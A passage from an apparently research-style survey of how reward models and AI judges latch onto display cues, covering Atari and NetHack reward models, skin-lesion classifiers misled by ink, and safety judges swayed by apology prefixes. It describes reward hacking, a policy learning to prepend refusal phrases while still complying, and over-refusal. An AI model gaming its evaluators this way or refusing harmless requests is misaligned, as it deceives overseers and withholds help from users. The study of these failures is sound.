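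The follow-up study also suggests that a reward model can learn about danger without a penalty display. In 15 held-out Seaquest recordings, the frame with the lowest predicted reward came just before a shark destroyed the submarine. The mask hid the lives counter and the oxygen meter, and the heat map showed that the predicted reward depended mainly on the submarine and the enemies near it. This is a single frame, chosen because it was the extreme case, but a visible lives counter could make this kind of judgement unnecessary.

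Masks can also cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that when the black rectangle was in a slightly different position in the human demonstrations than in the policy's own frames, scores dropped to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The failure was in the policy, which had learned partly by imitation.

Researchers still remove displays from game footage, but for other purposes. *GameScrub* (2026) trains a network to erase them from recorded play so that world models, which learn to simulate a game, learn the scene without the interface. The paper does not involve evaluators, and nobody seems to have repeated the Seaquest experiment on a more recent reward model.

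### Policies that play by the clock

Game-playing policies also rely on displays. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied policies for *Sonic the Hedgehog* that earned reward for moving to the right. They trained on 47 levels and tested on 11 others. Heat maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with background objects such as clouds. The game is deterministic enough that the timer correlates with progress through a level. A policy that received only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

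Covering the scoreboard during training modestly improved play on the unseen levels, by roughly 10 per cent. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where runs typically differed by about 40. Song and colleagues use "observational overfitting" to describe a policy's dependence on parts of the picture that have no bearing on how the game works. In a simplified control problem where they could vary the amount of irrelevant input, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of that amount.

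A policy can play well without using the right information. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) added "hint pixels" to Atari frames and trained policies to predict an expert's moves. Comparison policies received random values in those pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but heat maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

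These results concern how a policy chooses actions, so they do not show that an evaluator would make the same mistake. However, an evaluator's shortcut may be easier to learn, because the Seaquest reward model only had to detect that a number had changed, while the Sonic policy had to learn which buttons to press at each reading of the clock.

### From a score to a lives counter

A lives counter helps a reward model predict labels only if losing a life affects them. In the Seaquest experiment, a frame in which the submarine was destroyed had a reward of 0, just like a frame in which nothing happened. So the experiment isn't evidence that reward models ignore lives counters.

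For human labels, Christiano and colleagues told raters that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad" and that a clip starting after a death was neither good nor bad. They also told raters to ignore how many lives the player had left. Under these rules, the number on the counter should not affect the label, but a drop in that number during a clip nearly always comes with a bad label. A reward model could detect the drop with the same pixel comparison that worked for the Seaquest score.

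The researchers withheld the program's direct signals for a lost life and the end of a game, because these reveal information about the task. But neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues list the lives counter among the things they covered, although a black rectangle over the score may also hide a counter beside it.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of exploring a dangerous maze, the score does not go down when the player dies, but the person rating clips for Ibarz and colleagues marked deaths as bad. The resulting policy was passive, whereas training succeeded when a program supplied the labels from the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failure partly to this disagreement about death and partly to rating mistakes, to which the game is unusually sensitive. A lives counter would have helped a reward model predict the person's labels but would have been of little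 use for predicting the program's. They did not test whether their reward model used the counter, and the policy's behaviour does not settle the question, because we would expect a policy to avoid all risk whether the model had learned to penalise the fall or the missing life.

A visible warning can also have too little effect. Ibarz and colleagues report covering only the score in Seaquest, which would have left the oxygen meter on the screen. Their policy still never learned to surface for air, because they had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed it. The reward model may have detected the oxygen level accurately, but the labels gave running out of air too little weight.

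When the labels penalise death, the Seaquest result is a good reason to expect a reward model to use a lives counter, since the score and the lives counter both sit in a fixed place and change when the event they track happens. The strength of the effect is harder to predict because players score often but have only a few lives to lose, which gives the model fewer examples of the lives counter changing. Some games also play a death scene before they update the counter, and if the scene lasts longer than the clip, no clip shows both the death and the drop in lives.

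Another difference is that a robot's warning lamp is sometimes wrong, whereas the Seaquest score changed exactly when the reward arrived. This made the score about as strong a shortcut as a display can offer.

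## When can a sign of failure raise the score?

An evaluator tends to score a sign of failure as good if, in its training data, approval is more common when the sign is present than when it is absent. This can happen because the labeler approves of attempts, including failed ones, or because failures are most common in the part of a task where the work is otherwise going well. The closest documented case comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon exploration game.

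### Llama 2 as a judge of NetHack messages

NetHack prints short messages, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's a wall", on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages in *Motif* to build a reward model without human judges. They recorded games played by policies that were learning to raise the game's score, and drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings. They then gave the two messages from each pair to the language model Llama 2 and asked which, if either, was more likely to show progress.

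The researchers then fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, counting "neither" as half a win for each message. The reward model's only input was the characters of the message. It did not receive the map or the player's health, so it could not check a message against what the player had done.

Klissarov and colleagues used one sentence in the prompt to tell Llama 2 what kind of play to favour. They compared three such sentences with a prompt that contained no hint.

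| Play the prompt favoured | Some messages that rose in the ranking | Change in the policy's play |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | "You hit the newt.", "You miss the newt.", "The goblin hits!", "Really attack the little dog?" | 150% more kills |
| Going down the dungeon | "In what direction?", "The door resists!", "You can see again." | 17% more descents |
| Collecting gold | "$ - 2 gold pieces.", "The door resists!", "It's solid stone." | 106% more gold |

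The paper's main text calls the leading messages in each group the "most preferred", but its appendix defines them as the messages whose rank rose furthest compared with the prompt that gave no hint. A message can rise a long way from the bottom and still rank below the middle. So the combat prompt raised the rank of "You miss the newt.", but the list does not show how high it finished.

Several of these messages report a failure or an injury. The game prints "You miss the newt." when the player's blow misses, and "The goblin hits!" when a goblin wounds the player. Klissarov and colleagues explain that "It's solid stone." appears when the player bumps into a wall. According to NetHack Wiki's *Door*, a door may resist when the player tries to open or close it, though this seldom happens to a strong and lucky character. In one example on that page, the chance is 1 in 184. A locked door instead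 requires a key, a spell or force. "The door resists!" therefore probably marks a failure that the player can overcome by trying again, and it also confirms that there is a door.

The message closest to a warning in these lists is "Really attack the little dog?", which asks the player to confirm an attack on a pet. Under the default prompt, which favoured a high score in general, a similar question about attacking a character called Sneem was among the lowest-ranked messages. The combat prompt moved the question about the dog up the ranking, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to that prompt calling for combat regardless of the target.

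### A reward that leaves out penalties

The policy did not receive the reward model's score directly. Klissarov and colleagues first subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. They then applied this rule to each message m:

reward = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r(m) is the adjusted score, N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and the threshold ε is the median score. The rule sets the lower half of the scores to zero and makes repeated messages worth less. Suppose a miss had an adjusted score of 0.8. The first miss would earn 0.8, the second 0.1 and the third 0.03. The total would never exceed about 0.96, however many times the message was repeated.

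A failure message can therefore earn the policy a reward or nothing, but it generally cannot bring a penalty. A possible exception arises when a few very high scores pull the average above the median. Messages between the two then pass the threshold with slightly negative scores, and the policy receives a small penalty for them. Messages below the threshold still bring no penalty, however bad they are. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards information at the bottom of the ranking, and accept this loss to reduce noise from an imperfect judge.

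The default ranking put a message about kicking the player's kitten near the bottom, but the threshold set its reward to zero. Policies trained on the learned reward alone killed their pet in about 33 per cent of games, with wide variation between runs, compared with 99 per cent for policies trained on the game's own score, which gives points for killing the pet. Withholding a reward was evidently enough to make the behaviour much less common. None of the policies received a penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have reduced the behaviour further.

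### A misread failure or a reward for trying?

Llama 2 misread some messages. In one sample answer, it took "It's solid stone." to mean that the player was standing on a stone floor. In another, it treated "There is a staircase up here" as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. With the default prompt, "It's a wall." was also among the highest-ranked messages. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages, which has nothing to do with success or failure.

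Misreading is a poor explanation for the combat messages, though. The word "miss" is hard to misunderstand, and under the default prompt "You miss it." and "It hits!" were both among the lowest-ranked messages. When the prompt favoured combat, misses and injuries rose in the ranking along with successful blows. We would expect this if Llama 2 treated all of them as evidence of a fight, since a player who attacks often will usually miss sometimes.

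The same reasoning applies to doors, since a player has to find a door and try to open it before it can resist. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory, meaning that they reward an event because it is likely to lead to something good. They note that people who train machines also give rewards this way. Such a reward makes sense if a hit earns more than a miss and a miss earns more than avoiding the fight. The published lists do not show whether the rewards follow that order, because they rank messages by how far they rose.

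The policies' results fit this interpretation. The policy trained with the combat prompt killed two and a half times as many monsters as the one trained without a hint, so any reward for missing did not stop it from learning to hit. But the researchers did not retrain a policy without the reward for misses, so we cannot tell whether that reward helped, harmed or had no effect on learning.

Another of their experiments shows how rewarding attempts can go wrong. They removed the division by N(m)³, so that a repeated message earned its full reward every time, and the method failed. Llama 2 had favoured attempts to use objects such as armour and weapons, which is normally good play, but the policy's controls did not include the actions needed to use them. The policies got stuck in endless loops, attempting things they could not do. A reward model that sees one message at a time cannot distinguish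 a first attempt from a hundredth, even though the hundredth may no longer deserve a reward.

Whether this counts as sign reversal depends on which outcomes are compared, since a miss may have scored higher than an uneventful screen but lower than a hit. A clean test would keep the conduct the same and add or remove the message, but that tells us little about a reward model whose input doesn't include the conduct. *Motif* is best described as a near case. It shows that a judge's instructions can raise the rank of a failure message, and that the reward model trained on the judge's answers carries the change into the policy's training.

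*Motif* is better known for a different failure. The researchers trained policies on the learned reward plus a bonus for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The policies earned the bonus in about 30 per cent of games, or 40 per cent according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, but they almost never left the first level. They ate a hallucinogenic monster and waited beside another monster until the game drew it as the Oracle. The bonus came from a hand-written check for the Oracle's symbol, so the policies exploited that check rather than the learned evaluator. D'Oro reports in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that policies trained on either reward alone did not do this, and that a slight rewording of Llama 2's prompt produced policies that went down to look for the real Oracle.

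While the player is hallucinating, the game shows "Hallu", a sign of impairment, at the bottom of the screen. If an evaluator were trained on screens from these games with the bonus as the label, nearly every success would show "Hallu" but only some of the failures would, so the evaluator could learn to score screens with "Hallu" higher. Klissarov and colleagues later required the player to be free of hallucinations, and their policies still found the Oracle, though less often.

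### Later systems

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea but collected the judgements while the policy was learning. In two of its three versions, a newer Llama model labels each message as helpful or not, and the policy receives 1 for a helpful message and 0 for any other, including neutral and lukewarm ones. The third version keeps the ranking but rewards only scores above a running average, so none of the three versions can penalise a message.

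The two simpler versions also don't distinguish a good message from a very good one. Zheng and colleagues point out that finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding hundreds. By the same logic, if the judge labelled both a hit and a miss as helpful, they would earn the same reward, and the sensible order of hit, miss and no fight would be lost.

Their prompt also specifies that "helpful" means helpful for solving the game, not informative to the player. A warning is often the most useful information on the screen, so a judge that confused the two meanings could approve of it because the player needed to know about the danger.

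*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses almost the same wording as *Motif* to obtain comparisons of NetHack messages. But Zheng and colleagues do not list the messages that their judge favoured, so their results cannot show whether newer language models still favour messages about failed attempts.

### When alarms are common in good work

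A failure sign can also get a high score even when every label is sensible. Suppose a robot arm has to fetch cups and place them on a crowded shelf. At first the arm is reaching for a cup and seldom touches anything, but later it is working among other cups, where light contact often sets off an alarm. People rate 200 clips and approve of the later stages more often because the job is nearly done.

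| Stage | Alarm | Clips | Rated good | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | on | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Advanced | off | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Early | on | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Early | off | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Both together | on | 90 | 49 | 54% |
| Both together | off | 110 | 43 | 39% |

Within each stage, the alarm lowers approval by 20 points. But when the two stages are pooled, approval is 15 points higher with the alarm on. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because approval is high in the advanced stage, which supplies 80 of the 90 clips with an alarm but only 20 of the 110 clips without one.

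A reward model fitted to comparisons would make the same mistake. Suppose people compare a random clip with the alarm on to a random clip with it off, and prefer a good clip to a bad one. Leaving out ties, they choose the alarm clip 65 per cent of the time. A model whose only input was the alarm would fit those choices best by scoring alarm clips about 0.62 points higher. If both clips always came from the same stage, people would choose the alarm clip in only 27 per cent of the advanced comparisons and 21 per cent of the early ones, and the model would learn to score the alarm as bad.

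The evaluator would also learn the right sign if it could recognise the stage perfectly from the image, but recognising it fairly well may not be enough. Suppose it identifies the stage correctly in 75 per cent of clips, and its errors are unrelated to the alarm and the rating. Among the clips it takes to be advanced, approval is 58 per cent with the alarm on and 50 per cent with it off. Among those it takes to be early, the figures are 46 and 33 per cent. Approval is therefore still higher with the alarm on in both groups. At 90 per cent accuracy, the first group shows the right sign, with approval at 59 per cent with the alarm on and 63 per cent with it off, but the second still shows the wrong one, at 34 and 31 per cent.

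In the collision example used to explain substitution, hitting the table both lit the lamp and led to the bad label, so the model at least correctly learned to lower the score when the lamp lit. Here, the stage of the task makes both the alarm and a good rating more likely. *Motif*'s messages have a similar structure, since players miss only in fights and must reach a door before it can fail to open. Llama 2 could infer the connection from the words, while a model trained on clips would learn it from how often the alarm and good ratings occur together.

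Nobody appears to have reported a reward model that learned to favour a real alarm in this way, but the arithmetic shows that it can happen even when raters label carefully. It is most likely when raters reward progress, alarms occur mostly in the difficult part of the job, and the alarm is easier to detect than the stage of the job.

### Punishment as a signal of reward

Psychologists found a comparable reversal in animals in the early 1960s. William Holz and Nathan Azrin gave pigeons food for pecking a key only during periods when the pecks also brought electric shocks. At other times, pecking brought neither. Later, when pecking no longer brought food, the birds pecked more when the shocks were on than when they were off, because the shock had become a sign that food was available. In *Punishment*, a review of research, Solomon (1964) notes that a punisher can act as a cue or even as a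 secondary reinforcer, something an animal will work for because it has previously come with a reward.

An experiment published in 1966 found the same effect in people. Researchers gave patients in a mental hospital a choice of two responses, and when they punished one response with a noise, every patient switched to the other. The researchers then paired the noise with rewards, and the patients began to respond in order to produce it.

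*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* revisits an older finding that may also be explained by what a punishment signals. In 1944 the psychologist William Estes reported that shocks made animals give up an unrewarded response sooner, but that responding increased again when the shocks stopped. The usual conclusion was that punishment has only a temporary effect. Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966 that the shock might instead have signaled whether a reward was available.

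These experiments support the statistical argument because they show that what a sign predicts can outweigh its unpleasantness. A pigeon already dislikes shocks, whereas a reward model trained from scratch starts with no penalty for a red lamp, so it should be easier to train the model to reward the lamp by mistake. This mistake is probably harder to produce in an evaluator built on a language model, which has already learned from text that alarms mean trouble. The comparison is limited because pecking corresponds to a policy's actions rather than an evaluator's scores, and because the pigeons learned from real food, while an evaluator learns from somebody's labels.

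### Punishment as communication

Labels from human teachers raise a separate problem because people often use rewards and punishments to communicate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two assumptions a teacher might make about a learner. The teacher might assume that the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible, or that it treats each reward or punishment as a comment on its last action.

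The difference matters when feedback accumulates. If a trainer gives a dog two points for each step towards a door and takes away one point for each step back, the points are clear as a comment on which way to go. But a dog that only wanted points could keep taking one step forward and one step back forever, gaining a point each time.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho and colleagues asked people to train virtual animals, first by responding to single actions and then while the animal learned over time. Both experiments fitted the second assumption better. A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues states this conclusion in its title, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. People who receive rewards and punishments also look for a message in them. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and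 colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

The usual method for training reward models treats every label as a measure of how good the behaviour was. But a person who watches a robot arm reach the cup for the first time and then drop it may approve of the clip as encouragement. If the clip also shows an error light, the model gets an example that pairs the light with approval. Similarly, Llama 2 may have ranked "The door resists!" higher because the message suggests that the player is on the right track.

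Ho and colleagues studied people teaching a learner and did not train reward models on the feedback. Someone choosing the better of two finished clips may not be trying to teach anyone, and the instructions can ask them to judge only the result. The experiments therefore give a reason to check what raters mean by their approval, but they do not show that encouragement has ever led a reward model to raise the score when a warning light appears.

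## What happens when the material already carries someone's verdict, such as ink marks or refusals?

Some signs record an earlier judgement of the thing the evaluator has to judge, whereas a warning lamp reacts to an event. For example, a doctor may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and a chatbot may begin its answer with an apology and a refusal. An evaluator trained on such material can score well by copying the earlier judgement. Some of the clearest tests of this use photographs of skin, because researchers can add a mark without changing the mole.

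### Surgical ink on moles

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Software can then estimate from the picture how likely the mole is to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images with diagnoses. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

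| Picture | Melanomas caught (sensitivity) | Moles cleared (specificity) | Moles wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 84.1% (90 of 107) | 15.9% (17 of 107) |
| Ink | 100% (23 of 23) | 45.8% (49 of 107) | 54.2% (58 of 107) |
| Ink cropped out | 100% (23 of 23) | 97.2% (104 of 107) | 2.8% (3 of 107) |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms. Without ink, the classifier flagged 39 lesions, of which 22 (56 per cent) were melanomas. With ink, it flagged 81, of which 23 (28 per cent) were melanomas.

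This is strong evidence because the lesion stayed the same and the researchers added the mark themselves. The cropped pictures are harder to interpret because they produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink. Cropping must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing distracting skin around the lesion.

The researchers suggest that the classifier learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images. This is plausible because doctors tend to mark lesions they plan to remove. But they did not retrain the classifier without the inked images, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Their heat maps also linked the false alarms to the ink, though the changes in the classifier's verdicts are stronger evidence.

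This error is a substitution in which the ink is the indicator. In a clinic, ink may be useful evidence because it reflects a doctor's suspicion, which is better than a guess. In the test, it carried no information because the researchers had inked every lesion.

The classifier still ranked the inked lesions fairly well. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen mole, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink seems to have raised most scores together, which pushed many moles over the fixed threshold for a diagnosis. A reward model fitted to comparisons depends on differences between scores, so a uniform rise might do it little harm. But if only some lesions have ink, an inked mole can score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUC for a fully inked set does not measure that risk.

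An evaluator that copies a verdict can mislead people even when the verdict is usually right. Suppose a doctor's suspicion raises the chance of melanoma from 50 to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. An independent second opinion of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A classifier that relies only on the doctor's ink marks will always agree with the doctor, so its agreement leaves the chance at 80 per cent. A doctor who mistakes that agreement for a second opinion will be too confident.

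### Scale bars and later classifiers

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas, but they added the marks digitally. The six marks were scale bars, the small rulers that camera makers print on pictures. Adding them digitally is a tighter control than taking a second photograph, because the lighting and camera angle cannot change.

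Without a scale bar, the classifier caught 87.0 per cent of the melanomas and cleared 87.9 per cent of the moles. None of the six bars significantly changed the share of melanomas it caught, but four cut the share of moles it cleared to between 0 and 43.9 per cent, so in the worst case it flagged every mole. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one of them to 0.520, barely better than chance.

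A scale bar does not state a verdict, but it could reflect a doctor's suspicion if doctors are more likely to measure moles that worry them. The experiment did not test this. The differences between the bars also matter for warnings in general, because an evaluator that ignores one design of warning lamp may still depend on another.

Such marks are still common in public training data. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, list surgical ink and rulers among the defects of ISIC 2019, a widely available set of skin images. *CAMEO* (2026) found that a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier uses repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the corner. It also cites earlier work in which classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the image. The rest of the image therefore contained a good deal of information about the diagnosis,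 although ink and rulers may have supplied only part of it.

A classifier can also treat a sign of medical attention as evidence of good health. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined the internal features of a melanoma classifier and found that it relied strongly on sticking plasters as evidence against melanoma. It used rulers slightly more as evidence for melanoma than against it. Plasters and ink both show that somebody has attended to the skin, but a classifier learns whether each counts for or against melanoma from the pictures in which it appears, as with the alarms in the cup-fetching example.

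None of these studies trained a policy on the classifier's scores. They show how an evaluator reacts to a mark, but not what a system would do if adding or removing one raised its score.

### Refusals in safety comparisons

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, often by comparing an answer that declines with one that complies. Refusals therefore tend to appear in the preferred answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured this tendency in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models favour the better answer to a prompt. A language model proposed simple patterns in the text, and statistical tests kept those that went with preferred or rejected answers. These are some of the patterns from the safety part of the benchmark:

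| Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for personal information, and a refusal phrase | preferred answer | 161 | 1.00 |
| Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | preferred answer | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Apology or refusal at the start | preferred answer | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | preferred answer | 10.2 | 0.67 |
| Numerals in the answer | rejected answer | 2.38 | 0.82 |

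Precision is the share of answers with the pattern that have the stated label. The odds ratio divides the odds of that label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. The main text of *UNMASK* gives an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its full list gives that value for the narrower pattern in the first row. A precision of exactly 1 would make the odds ratio infinite, so the published figures must involve rounding or a correction for empty categories. These figures mean that the people who built the benchmark almost always preferred these refusals.

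The figures for apologetic words are easier to interpret. Answers with such words were preferred 89 per cent of the time, and the odds ratio of 25.5 implies that other answers were preferred about 24 per cent of the time. An apology is therefore a strong clue, though weaker than the alarm in the earlier worked example. That alarm was right 95 per cent of the time, which gives an odds ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. An alarm with an odds ratio of 25.5 would be right about 83 per cent of the time.

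Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses this correlation in the data. A model may not use even a strong correlation. In their experiments on other text, neither of two classifiers used a pattern with an odds ratio of 10. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, so the figures do not describe the data used to train reward models. They do mean that a reward model could score well on the safety part by favouring apologies, and that its score would not show this.

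### When refusing is the right answer

If somebody asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address, "I can't share that" is the right answer. The chatbot declines by saying those words, so a reward model that scores them highly is scoring the conduct. The precision of 1.00 for personal information may just mean that the benchmark's labels are sensible. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about classifiers that judge whether a review is favourable. Words of praise go with favourable reviews because praise is what the classifier has to detect.

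A refusal phrase is a spurious signal when it doesn't match what the answer does or what the request deserves. A chatbot can apologise for not sharing someone's address and then share it anyway. It can also refuse a harmless question, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, which developers call over-refusal and which here withholds useful safety advice.

A refusal is good if the request is harmful and bad if it is harmless, so the correct rule depends on both the request and the answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof about shortcuts concerned a rule of this form. If nine in ten requests in a safety dataset are harmful, "refusals are good" is right nine times in ten, and a network may learn that instead. The comparison is loose because their network was trained from scratch, whereas a reward model built on a language model can already recognise many harmful requests. But a dataset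 with only harmful requests has no examples to teach even that model when refusing is wrong.

### An apology before the answer

The closest text equivalent of the ink experiment is in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* (2025). They collected answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and asked 11 language models to judge which of two answers was safer. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, so the correct verdict was a tie. For example, one answer apologized and then gave the same tweets promoting a conspiracy theory as the other.

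In a second test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two chatbots, added the apology to every answer from one of them, and measured how much this raised that chatbot's win rate. This table gives the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Same answer: wins minus losses for the apologetic version | Different answers: change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
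| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic version of the same answer, although the dangerous content was still there. The effect was much smaller when the two answers differed, probably because real differences in safety then decided most verdicts. Even so, a change of 15 points could reverse the order of two chatbots that are about equally safe.

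These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may react differently. They also worked from instructions, without training on the task's labels, so the result is weaker evidence about reward models. It is still good evidence that an evaluator can accept a statement of refusal without checking whether the answer complies.

The fact that apologies often accompany safe answers does not fully explain why they helped. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested a closing offer to help with something else, which chatbots commonly make after a refusal. In the same-answer test, the offer moved the results by at most 17 points in either direction, and usually by much less. The judges may have responded to the apology's meaning, or their training may have tied apologies more closely to safety than these offers.

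In tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, larger models agreed with human raters more often than smaller models from the same family, but the apology did not consistently sway them less.

### A warning after the answer

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a similar edit on trained reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly. They ended the better answer with a one-sentence warning that it "may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one with a one-sentence assurance that it was helpful and safe. In one published example, a reward model had correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date delegates signed the US Declaration of Independence. After the edits, it preferred 4 July.

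The reversals occurred in all four models tested, including one trained specifically for safety. But the main results cover only pairs that the edits had reversed, so they do not show how often such edits succeed. The researchers also changed both answers at once, so a reversal might be due to the warning, the assurance or the two together.

The experiment assumes that the better answer remains better with the warning attached. That is debatable, because a false warning is a flaw, and a reader who did not know the date would have reason to trust the answer less. An evaluator could fairly deduct points for the warning, but it makes a mistake when the deduction outweighs the difference between a true answer and a false one.

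The two results are compatible, even though the apology raised scores and the warning apparently lowered them. An apology implies that the chatbot has declined a bad request, while this warning describes the answer itself as bad. In both cases, the evaluators' scores tended to follow the verdict in the text, much as the skin classifier's predictions followed the ink marks. The causes may differ, though, because a language model may have learned what "harmful" means before anyone trains it to score answers.

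### Safety features inside a reward model

Another way to find out what a reward model uses is to examine its internal activity. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and analysed them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their list had 16,384 features. They scored each by how differently it behaved in preferred and rejected answers:

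s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activity in preferred answers, h⁻ is its total in rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. A positive score means the feature was more active in preferred answers. C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that received full marks.

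The top feature had a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred answers as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as a feature for content that contains or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which one would expect to find in the rejected answers. This is possibly because good refusals often name the harm, in which case the feature might respond to any discussion of harm, including criticism of it. Shi and colleagues did not test this by editing the wording, and GPT-4o's description alone is not enough to establish what the feature detects.

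The analysis also cannot show how far the reward model relies on stock refusal phrases. The GPT-4o step was meant to discard features that distinguish the answers but are irrelevant to safety, so it may have removed a feature for the word "sorry", or equally may have kept it as a sign of refusal, which the paper treats as safe behaviour.

The researchers showed that a few comparisons can have a large effect. They reversed the labels of the 0.5 per cent of pairs in which the safety features most strongly favoured the preferred answer, about 500 pairs, and retrained the smaller of their two models. Its score on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 83.1. When they reversed the same number of labels at random, the score was 93.2. With 5 per cent of labels reversed, the scores were 71.8 for the selected pairs and 92.8 for random ones. Neither targeted reversal hurt performance on ordinary chat.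 If the most influential pairs share the same refusal wording, the model will have few chances to learn to distinguish the wording from the refusal itself.

### A mark the policy can write itself

The skin classifier's mistake does not become more common with repetition, because moles cannot add ink marks to themselves. A chatbot, however, can add an apology to any answer with a few words. This is easier than hiding a warning lamp, which requires the robot arm to keep its forearm in the right place while it works.

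Suppose a policy is trained with two evaluators, one that gives 4 points for safety and another that gives 3 points for answering the question. A sound safety evaluator scores the content of the answer, but a faulty one gives 4 points to any answer that contains a refusal phrase, so the policy might learn to include one regardless of the content.

| What the policy does | Sound evaluator, harmful request | Sound evaluator, harmless request | Faulty evaluator, any request |
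|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Apologises, then answers | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Refuses | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the sound evaluator, the policy gets the most reward by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The faulty evaluator rewards it most for apologising and then answering everything, including the harmful requests, and would record the policy as perfectly safe.

But a policy learns only from answers it tries, and chatbots seldom apologise and then comply. If the policy never tries that combination, its best remaining choice under the faulty evaluator is to refuse everything, because 4 points beat 3. The same evaluator mistake can produce either disguised compliance or over-refusal, depending on what the policy tries. A real evaluator would probably give some weight to both the content and the phrase, making both failures milder.

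An evaluator that penalises warnings that an answer may be misleading creates a different incentive. A policy can raise its score by leaving out the warning, even when the answer is doubtful, and by adding an assurance that the answer is safe, if the evaluator rewards such assurances. The reader would then lose a true warning without getting a better answer.

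## Do AI judges of computer screens rely on error messages, or overlook them?

A software agent using a computer writes part of what its judge reads, just as a chatbot can add an apology to its own answer. The agent explains each step and usually ends by reporting that the task is done. The judge also receives screenshots, which may show an error message that contradicts the report. Published evidence suggests that current judges give the report too much weight and the screenshots too little, which is the opposite of substitution.

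### How a judge scores a run

*OSReward*, which appeared in July 2026, is the broadest test of such judges. Each judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions for every step of a run, but only the last five screenshots. It has no tools, so it cannot open a saved file or view an earlier screen. Developers can use the judges' verdicts to compare agents, select training examples or reward an agent in reinforcement learning.

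The researchers gave the 27 judges 1,019 runs from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers examined the runs on which they disagreed. About 57 per cent of the runs were failures. The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones that had divided the annotators. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | All runs: successes accepted | All runs: failures caught | Hard runs: successes accepted | Hard runs: failures caught |
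|---|---|---|---|---|
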